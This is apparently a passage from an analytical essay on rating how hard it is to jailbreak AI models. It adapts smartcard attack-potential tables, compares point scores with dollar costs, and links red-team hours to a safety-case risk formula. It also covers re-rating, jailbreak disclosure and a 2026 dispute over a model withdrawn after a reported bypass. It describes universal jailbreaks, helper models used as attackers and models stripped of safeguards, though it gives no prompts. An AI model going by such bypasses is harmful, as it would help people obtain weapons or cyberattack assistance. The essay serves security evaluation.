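Access matters most for the jailbreak that took three months to find. The team needs the chatbot for more than a month and the developer keeps closing the team's accounts, so access meets the general table's definition of "difficult", which adds 10 points. Evaluators who don't consider a closed account a real loss could rate access as unlimited instead. The total would then be 22, and the model would meet AVA_VAN.4 but not AVA_VAN.5.

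### What the two tables miss

In the general table, the $58 jailbreak scores one point higher than the seven-hour one. This seems backwards, and it happens because any time up to a day scores 0. The Institute's two systems, which took 10 minutes and seven hours to jailbreak, would both score 0 for time. In the smartcard table, they would differ by one point.

The general table's threshold is also far above the jailbreak times that testers have reported. If one expert with public information, unlimited access and an ordinary computer can jailbreak a model within two weeks, the attack scores at most 6 + 2 = 8, and the model fails at every level. The Institute's published expert times for successful jailbreaks are all shorter than a day. A laboratory could correctly fail all of those models, but buyers could not tell from the results which was stronger.

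A different problem with the smartcard table is that it gives exploitation only 2 points however hard the jailbreak was to find, because someone who copies it needs no skill, hardly any time and only a computer. Exploitation might even score zero, by analogy with a master key that opens every card. In that case, a jailbreak that took three months to find and needed fewer than ten accounts would score 15, and the model would get no rating.

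A jailbreak that is this easy to copy cannot reach the top band if it needs only public information. Identification can then score at most 6 for time, 7 for expertise, 3 for samples and 7 for equipment. Adding 2 points for exploitation gives at most 25, while AVA_VAN.5 requires 31, so a developer could improve its filters for years without getting past AVA_VAN.4.

Being this strict is reasonable because one forum post can give everyone a universal jailbreak. But the attacker may keep it private, or the developer may block it the next day. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of widely shared ones. If a practised user has to spend two hours adapting a blocked jailbreak, exploitation scores 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 instead of 2. Readers can't tell from a single total whether a model's points come from the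 difficulty of finding the jailbreak or of reusing it.

### A scale with finer steps and two totals

ENISA's table for hardware in protective casings is a precedent for adjusting the values to suit a particular technology. A scale for jailbreaks could keep most of the smartcard table and make three changes.

The time score would rise by 1 point each time the hours of work double:

*time score* = 2 + log₂(*hours*),

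rounded to a whole number and never below 0. Fifteen minutes scores 0, one hour 2, seven hours 5, a 40-hour week 7 and ENISA's 180-hour working month 9. The hours are those of one attacker or team, not of a crowd of competitors.

Testers would also report separate totals for *finding* and *reuse*. The finding total uses the smartcard table's identification points for everything except time, and the reuse total uses the table's exploitation points, with accounts in place of samples.

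Alongside the two totals, they would report the share of requests on which the jailbreak works. As with biometrics, effort alone is not enough to rate an attack. Two jailbreaks may each take an expert seven hours to find, but one that works on 89% of requests is much more useful than one that works on 20%. Ideally, a jailbreak would count as working on a request only if the model's answer was correct.

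| | Time | Other finding points | Finding | Reuse | Works on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $58 find | 3 | 2 + 3 | 8 | 2 | At least 75% of requests |
| Seven-hour find | 5 | 5 + 1 | 11 | 2 | 89% |
| Three-month find (1,620 hours) | 13 | 7 + 2 + 3 | 25 | 2 | 80% (assumed) |

The three jailbreaks are now in a sensible order. The Institute's two systems would differ by 5 points for time instead of 0 or 1. The smartcard bands no longer apply, because ENISA set them for the old point values and a single total.

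Developers would also get credit in the reuse score for account controls, even though these often do little to stop a jailbreak from working. Suppose somebody with a copied jailbreak wants 100 answers, but the developer closes each account after five answers. The person needs 20 accounts, which takes five hours if each takes 15 minutes to open. Reuse then scores 4 for time, 2 for accounts and 2 for equipment, a total of 8. Without the closures, the total would be 2. The finding score is the same either way if the search needed only one account.

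#### Checking the points against measurements

If each point meant a doubling of effort, the 14-point gap would make the jailbreak that took three months to find 2¹⁴, or about 16,000, times as hard to find as the one that took seven hours. That seems far too high, since it took only about 230 times as many hours. The rest of the difference comes from point values borrowed from smartcard evaluations, and nobody has checked whether those values suit jailbreaks.

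The 2 points for the 40 accounts are probably too many. They imply four times the effort, but if each account takes ten minutes to open, all 40 take less than seven hours, which is very little compared with 1,620 hours. For a chatbot that doesn't verify identity, it would be better to count only the time spent opening accounts.

The value for expertise looks more reasonable. The smartcard table gives an expert 5 points more than a layman. At one point per doubling, the expert's 12-fold and 26-fold advantages over random search in FAR.AI's test convert to 3.6 and 4.7 points. The comparison is rough because it involves only one expert and uses attempts rather than hours.

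Testers could set better-founded values than those in the existing tables by timing experts and practised users on the same model. If half of the experts succeed within 30 hours and half of the practised users within 240, the ratio is 8, or three doublings, which would match the 3-point difference in the table. If the practised users needed only 120 hours, the difference should be 2 points. The testers would have to repeat the measurements as attack methods changed.

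### False precision, luck and AI attackers

One objection is that a number like 11 looks more precise than the evidence behind it. Car-security analysts have the same problem. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026), a guide to rating attacks on car electronics, shows that the points for time and expertise can change by up to 16 depending on what experts already know. That is more than the width of the high, medium or low feasibility band (14, 6 and 5 points respectively). In the guide's example, an attack that disturbs a chip with an electromagnetic pulse can receive any of the four possible ratings, depending on the state of knowledge and the attacker's access.

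Jailbreak scores would be at least as uncertain. A single seven-hour result has a range of 2 to 280 hours, so its time score could be anywhere from 3 to 10 and its finding score anywhere from 9 to 16. Testers should report that range. It is narrow enough to distinguish the seven-hour find from the three-month one but not from the $58 one, and a table of single scores would hide this.

Luck plays a part in finding a prompt that fools a model, but evaluators can often express it as the time an attacker would need. About one in 16 random combinations gave a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, so an attacker who tries them at random has an even chance of succeeding within 11 tries. Skill matters too, because 77% of the expert's choices worked, and most attackers with that expert's judgment would succeed on the first try. Luck can't be converted into time when the developer closes accounts quickly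 and the attacker can't replace them, because the number of tries is then limited, as with a phone that locks after five failures.

AI attackers are harder to score because a helper model that plans the attack supplies expertise, but the attacker acquires it like equipment. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* (2025) tested four automated attacks on more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models to relate success to the capability gap between the two. It therefore measures the helper's capability, whereas the smartcard table would probably class any cheap subscription as standard equipment, however capable the model is.

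The classification greatly affects the score. If a novice with a helper model could repeat the seven-hour find in the same time, the finding score would drop from 11 to 6, because the 5 points for an expert would disappear and the subscription would count as standard equipment. That drop would be correct, since the attack would be within a novice's reach. Evaluators should score the skill the human needs, name the helper model and the date, and calculate the score with and without the model. The lower total should count, as it does with open samples.

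Evaluators should also check whether the helper model will agree to take part. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* removed the safeguards from open models before using them as attackers. A helper's refusal may be only a small obstacle. FAR.AI used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write harmful test requests, and low-skill attackers could jailbreak that model almost every time.

### Points or dollars

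The main alternative to a points scale is to measure what the attack costs in dollars. Timm and colleagues call a model's safeguards weak if finding a universal jailbreak costs less than $500, moderate from $500 to $5,000 and strong above that. Dollar amounts add up properly, most buyers understand them, and nobody has to decide how many points an expert is worth.

The three finds can also have prices. Assume that an expert costs $150 an hour and a practised user $50.

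| | Finding score | Calculation | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $58 find | 8 | $58 + 1 hour of setup | $108 |
| Seven-hour find | 11 | 7 × $150 | $1,050 |
| Three-month find | 25 | 1,620 × $150 | $243,000 |

The prices rank the jailbreaks in the same order as the points, but the gaps between them are easier to believe. The jailbreak that took three months to find costs about 230 times as much as the one that took seven hours, rather than 16,000 times as much, though the three-month price leaves out accounts and computing.

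But dollar figures also have to separate the cost of finding a jailbreak from the cost of reusing it. If a practised user spends 180 hours building the toolkit, the first jailbreak of Grok 4.5 costs about $9,100, which would make its safeguards "strong". The next one costs $108, and anyone who copies a working jailbreak pays almost nothing.

The price also depends on factors unrelated to safeguards. Under FAR.AI's formula, a developer that doubled its prices would double its apparent robustness. The attacker's method affects the price too. By median cost, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are weak against an attacker who uses FAR.AI's quick first test, but moderate against one who skips it.

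Money can't buy everything an attack requires. A terrorist group with $243,000 may not find three specialists willing to work for it, and a developer's secret filter design has no market price. A points table at least has a row for secret information, even if the number of points is arbitrary.

Dollars seem better than points for comparing models under one automated test, provided that testers use the same price per request for every model. They are less useful for deciding which attackers a model can withstand. A $5,000 attack could come from a novice with a large computing bill or an expert who works for 33 hours. A spending limit on new accounts might stop the novice but would hardly affect the expert. If testers publish the hours, skill, accounts and equipment behind an attack, readers can calculate both the points and the price, but they can't work out those details from either number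 alone.

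## Choosing the attacker an AI system must withstand and rating it again

If the easiest known jailbreak for a model has a finding score of 11, a buyer still has to decide whether that is hard enough. Common Criteria evaluators take their pass mark from the AVA_VAN level, which names an attacker. AI safeguards have no such levels, so someone has to settle four things before testing starts:

- which harm the safeguards should prevent, such as an attack with a biological weapon
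- who might attempt it
- what skills, money, tools and accounts those people have
- how much effort most of them would make before they gave up or somebody caught them.

The pass mark is the effort that would stop nearly all attackers. Finding a jailbreak and reusing it need separate pass marks, because the person who finds it may not be the one who does harm with it. A skilled hobbyist might post a jailbreak for fun, and a novice might copy it to do harm. The finding score therefore has to be high enough to stop the most skilled people who might publish a jailbreak, and the reuse score has to be high enough to stop anyone who might misuse it.

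### Existing reference points

The least demanding starting point is the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which FAR.AI published with its leaderboard in July 2026. A model fails the standard if known or easily discoverable versions of common jailbreaks reliably get it to give usable help with cyberattacks or weapons capable of mass casualties. Timm and colleagues argue that developers can meet the standard with defences that several of them already use and have described publicly.

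A model that fails the standard is easy to jailbreak. But the standard leaves out adaptive attacks, so a skilled person may still need only an afternoon to jailbreak a model that passes. In this respect the standard resembles AVA_VAN.1, where evaluators look for publicly known weaknesses. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models need more testing. Both seem good uses for a cheap test, as long as nobody treats a pass as proof of security.

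Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, describe much stronger attackers in their study of how to protect a model's weights from theft. These attackers range from opportunistic criminals to nation states with large resources, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a co-author's company. The team estimated which of 38 attack methods each class of attacker could carry out, and defined five levels of security. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the five classes to trade secrets about how to build models. It describes the protection needed against each class and lets the reader choose the class, much as a developer chooses an AVA_VAN level.

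The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) quantifies the resources of one such attacker. The Code helps developers of general-purpose AI comply with the EU's AI Act, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as voluntary. Developers who sign it must protect their models' weights against groups comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Such a group already has infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company.

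This would be an extremely demanding pass mark for jailbreaks. Ten people working for three months would put in 5,400 hours, using ENISA's figure of 180 hours a month. Every model would fail for which the AI Security Institute has published how long experts took to jailbreak it.

For misuse, the Code requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", with jailbreaking as an example, but it doesn't define "sufficiently". Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises a related rule in the Code's Appendix 3.2, which says that when developers test what a model can do, their methods must match the abilities of the people who might misuse it, for example in their use of tools and fine-tuning. The rule doesn't cover safeguards, but the same principle would suit jailbreak tests. For example, a developer worried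 about organised criminals shouldn't test only with novices.

Many developers have their own frameworks for managing severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first to September 2023, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with one by November 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that these frameworks set capability thresholds, and that a developer has to add safeguards once a model reaches a threshold and could enable serious harm. A pass mark also has to specify how much effort those safeguards must withstand, which a capability threshold does not.

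### From red-team hours to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could calculate that effort. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one is for a hypothetical AI assistant, and the attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 and little or no experience in the relevant field. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

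The developer would proceed as follows:

1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to ask.
2. Red-teamers try to get answers, and the developer records how many requests each of them has fulfilled after each amount of time.
3. A separate team measures how long it takes to replace a banned account. The developer adds this time whenever a red-teamer does something that would have led to a ban.
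4. A mathematical model converts the delays into an estimate of how many more attempts would succeed each year because of the assistant.
5. The developer releases the assistant only if the expected extra harm is below a limit it has chosen.
6. Testing continues after release. If the forecast approaches the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

The red-teamers should be at least as capable as the novices they represent. Clymer and colleagues want them to earn bonuses for success and own no shares in the developer, since a shareholder might not try hard if success would delay a release.

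#### The calculation

The expected harm per year is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p(t) f(t) dt*,

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the average damage from a successful one, *p(t)* is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how long novices are willing to keep trying.

Safeguards add to the time a novice needs. Write *p₁* for the chance of success with an unprotected assistant and *p₂* for the chance with safeguards. If a novice makes *Q* requests a day, and *E(r)* is the extra time needed to get *r* of them past the safeguards, then

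*p₂*(*r*/*Q* + *E(r)*) = *p₁*(*r*/*Q*).

The novice gets just as far as before, but later, and some people will have given up by then. The assistant's contribution to the harm is *R* with the protected assistant minus *R* with no assistant. (The printed formula for "no assistant" contains *p₁*, which must be a misprint, because safeguards would then appear to make the world safer than if the assistant didn't exist.)

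Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Ten novices a year attempt an attack whose plan requires answers to 150 requests. Each makes three requests a day, so with an unprotected assistant they complete the plan in 50 days. Without an assistant, it takes 250 days. Anyone who completes the plan has a 1% chance of success.

| | Days needed | Novices who persist | Successful attacks per year | Added by the assistant |
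|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 250 | 2% | 0.002 | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 50 | 40% | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| Each request takes an extra day | 200 | 5% | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| One universal jailbreak takes 5 days to find | 55 | 38% | 0.038 | 0.036 |

Suppose the developer's limit is 0.005 additional successful attacks per year. Then at most 7% of novices may persist, since 10 × 1% × (7% − 2%) = 0.005. The pass mark is the number of days after which no more than 7% are still trying. Safeguards that add a day to each request easily meet this mark.

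The last row is more worrying because an attacker has to find a universal jailbreak only once and can then use it for all 150 requests. Even if finding it takes five days, far longer than the AI Security Institute's experts have needed, the risk hardly falls. A developer whose system has a known universal jailbreak would have to argue that novices can't find or copy it, that account bans will slow them down, or that it can block the jailbreak before they finish.

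#### Time to react

Clymer and colleagues simulated what happens if a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. In their example, the risk took three months to exceed the limit because novices need a long time to carry out an attack, so a developer that reacts within a month would be in time. They chose both the month and the simulation's settings for illustration, and a real developer would have to justify its own.

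The argument is much weaker if an attack takes only days or needs only a few answers. The model also assumes that a fixed number of people make an attempt each year, that attempts are independent, and that an assistant affects the risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. But a famous jailbreak might encourage more people to try, and they might share what they learn.

Clymer and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions are false, but think that developers can choose values that overstate the risk. That may be difficult for the most important input, how long a would-be terrorist keeps trying, which comes from a survey of experts. If the experts say that 5% would persist for 200 days and the truth is 15%, the safeguards in the third row fail. But developers who are too cautious could raise false alarms and needlessly delay useful products.

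Even so, this seems the best available way to set a pass mark. It connects red-team hours to a decision, and someone who disagrees with the decision can point to the number they dispute.

### If attackers choose the weakest model

One objection to rating models separately is that an attacker who fails with one can try another. FAR.AI raises this objection in its own announcement and concludes that the safety of the whole market depends greatly on its weakest models.

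For a harm that requires capability *c*, the effort that matters is

min *P(m)*, over all available models *m* with capability of at least *c*,

where *P(m)* is the effort needed to jailbreak model *m*. Suppose models A, B and C have finding scores of 25, 11 and 3, and all three can explain how to make a certain explosive. The attacker will use C, so raising A's score to 30 achieves nothing. But if only A can find software flaws that top experts miss, anyone who wants that help has to jailbreak A.

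Models with weak safeguards can be nearly as capable as the leading models. F5 Labs (2026) reported in July that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8 on F5's measure of capability. On F5's security index, GLM-5.2 scored about 47, compared with 93 for Claude Sonnet 5.

Scores for individual models are still useful for the most capable models, which can do things that others can't. They are also useful when the target is a particular product, because someone who wants to misuse the AI agent that runs a company's servers can't switch to a different agent. A regulator also needs them to find out which model is the weakest.

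The objection also affects the safety case, because the developer has to decide whether "no assistant" means a world without this assistant or a world without any assistant. If attackers could use a rival's unprotected model, the developer can argue that its own weak safeguards add almost no risk. The rival can make the same argument, so both models would pass.

The EU's Code applies this kind of reasoning to theft, exempting a developer from its rules on protecting weights if a more capable model is already free to download. This makes sense, since there is little point in stealing a model that is worse than a free one. The Code's commitment on safeguards against misuse has no such exemption, so two developers can't each claim one because of the other's model.

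### When to rate a model again

A smartcard stays the same for years while attacks on it improve. With a chatbot, the product can change every week too, so a rating should name the exact version and the date. These events should trigger a new one:

| What changes | What testers should do |
|---|---|
| The developer updates the model or its filters | Retry old jailbreaks and search for new ones, in every type of harm |
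| Someone publishes a universal jailbreak | Score its reuse immediately |
| Researchers develop a new class of attack | Repeat the search with the new method |
| The model gets new tools or starts working as an agent | Check which jailbreaks survive longer tasks, and what harm they now allow |
| Helper models become more capable or cheaper | Recalculate the skill and time an attacker needs |

An update can make a model stronger in one area and weaker in another. In FAR.AI's tests with expert-chosen attacks, Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks for biology and Grok 4.5 had none. But Timm and colleagues found that Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more, in each of the other four domains. A retest of biology alone would have shown a clear improvement.

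New classes of attack can make old evidence obsolete even if the developer changes nothing. For example, only one universal jailbreak got past Anthropic's classifiers in about 3,700 hours of public attack, but an automated method later got past classifiers of the same kind.

The EU's Code already has rules on when developers must update their risk reports, and ratings could follow the same timetable. Before releasing a model, developers must state the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for considering it safe would no longer hold. One such condition could be somebody publishing a universal jailbreak. They must update the report if one of these conditions occurs, if the model's abilities or uses change materially, or if a serious incident or near miss suggests a problem. If they deliberately change the model, they must finish the update before releasing the change. The European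 Commission also expects a new report at least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with some exceptions.

### How far a patch restores the score

The developer of a chatbot service can repair it for every user at once. A card issuer often can't repair cards already in people's wallets, and nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

A patch raises the score only as far as the next easiest attack. If testers know of three universal jailbreaks with finding scores of 8, 11 and 25, blocking the first raises the model's score to 11. Blocking the second as well raises it to 25, unless there is an easier one they haven't found. Testers should also check how long it takes to adapt the blocked jailbreaks.

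In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way to bypass the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that a new classifier blocks this technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so evaluators should report the new rate of mistaken refusals with the new score.

A rating should report repair time separately from the finding and reuse scores. If one developer blocks a published jailbreak within a day and another takes three months, novices have about 90 times as long to use it on the second model, even if both models had the same scores beforehand. In Clymer's example, the developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours using jailbreaks it has detected or that people have reported.

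### Reporting jailbreaks

Developers can't block a jailbreak until they know about it, and outsiders often have trouble telling them. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe the options for reporting jailbreaks as of August, drawing partly on their own experience of doing so. Barton-Cooper works at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Gleave leads FAR.AI.

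| Developer | How to report a jailbreak | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons | Bounty programme | Acceptance into the programme and a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, cyberattacks with Fable 5 | Open programme without payment | No such agreement; researchers coordinate the date of publication |
| OpenAI, weapons | Bounty programme | Acceptance into the programme and a non-disclosure agreement |
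| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal form in the product | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI | Email address | Barton-Cooper got only an automated reply |
| Meta | Outside the scope of its vulnerability programme | – |

The agreements can stop researchers from publishing a jailbreak even after the developer has fixed it. It is also unclear whether researchers may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Some secrecy is necessary because publishing a working jailbreak too early would help attackers, but secrecy with no end date also hides how often safeguards fail and how long repairs take.

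Barton-Cooper and Gleave want confidentiality agreements to cover harmful answers and full prompts but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a waiting period. They also want reporting programmes to run all year, and developers to publish their rules for grading jailbreaks and let an independent expert hear appeals. Developers currently grade reports about their own products, usually by unpublished rules, and have a reason to grade them as minor.

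For the longer term, they propose an independent organisation that would receive reports, grade them, warn all the affected developers and set a deadline for publication. They model it on CERT/CC, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC but depends on developers choosing to respond.

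This organisation would also publish how often jailbreaks occur, how severe they are and how long each developer takes to fix them. If its report form had fields for the hours, skill, accounts and equipment each jailbreak took, it could collect the data for attack potential scores with almost no extra work.

Developers who sign the EU's Code must give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. They can't delay those evaluators' publications by more than 30 business days unless there is an exceptional need, for example because publishing would materially increase the risk. The rule doesn't protect anyone else who discovers a jailbreak.

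### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The lack of agreed rules became a serious problem in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 together with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

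Anthropic and outside observers agree that the order followed a report of a jailbreak by Amazon researchers, but they disagree on how serious it was. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary published by the Washington think tank CNAS while Fable 5 was still offline, Anthropic described the jailbreak as potentially narrow and complained that it had received only "verbal evidence", while the administration stressed that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS also writes that several other companies had jailbroken the model, and that the government acted after Anthropic didn't immediately fix the problem and disable access, but Anthropic's later account mentions neither point.

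According to Anthropic, the technique got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The company reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. It also says that government researchers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

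Anthropic also stated on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. According to CNAS, the model's system card reports that the AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Both statements can be true if that jailbreak wasn't universal, but they give very different impressions of how hard the model was to attack.

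#### What an agreed severity scale could have added

Anthropic's draft severity scale, published after the episode, rates a jailbreak as "informational" if it gives attackers nothing beyond the tools they already have. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which graders may raise, for instance if no fix is available soon, but not lower.

If such a scale had been in place on 12 June, both sides would have known to start by trying the same tasks on other models. The jailbreak would have been in the lowest category if Anthropic's results are right, while if the government had evidence of something only Fable 5 could do, the comparison would have shown it. The parties could then have argued about test results instead of the reputation of whoever reported the jailbreak.

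A weakness of this rule is that as freely available models improve, more jailbreaks will count as informational, even if the help they provide is just as dangerous. The rule also clears Anthropic in its own case. CNAS's proposed scale considers available alternatives too, but combines them with how dangerous the material is. It adds a separate factor for whether a jailbreak works in one exchange, a conversation or a long task in which the model acts as an agent. CNAS wants two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, to reproduce and assess each reported jailbreak.

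An attack potential score would not have resolved the dispute. None of these accounts says how much time or skill Amazon's researchers needed, and even a jailbreak that took ten minutes might have exposed nothing important. The parties first needed to agree on a list of what the safeguards were supposed to block.

Anthropic published a detailed list of this kind only after the model's return. Anthropic expects Fable 5's classifiers to allow many requests to find vulnerabilities that other models can find, but to block requests to develop exploits. By that list, finding the vulnerabilities was probably a minor lapse. The safeguards should apparently have blocked the code that exploited one of them, even though every other model in Anthropic's test could write it.
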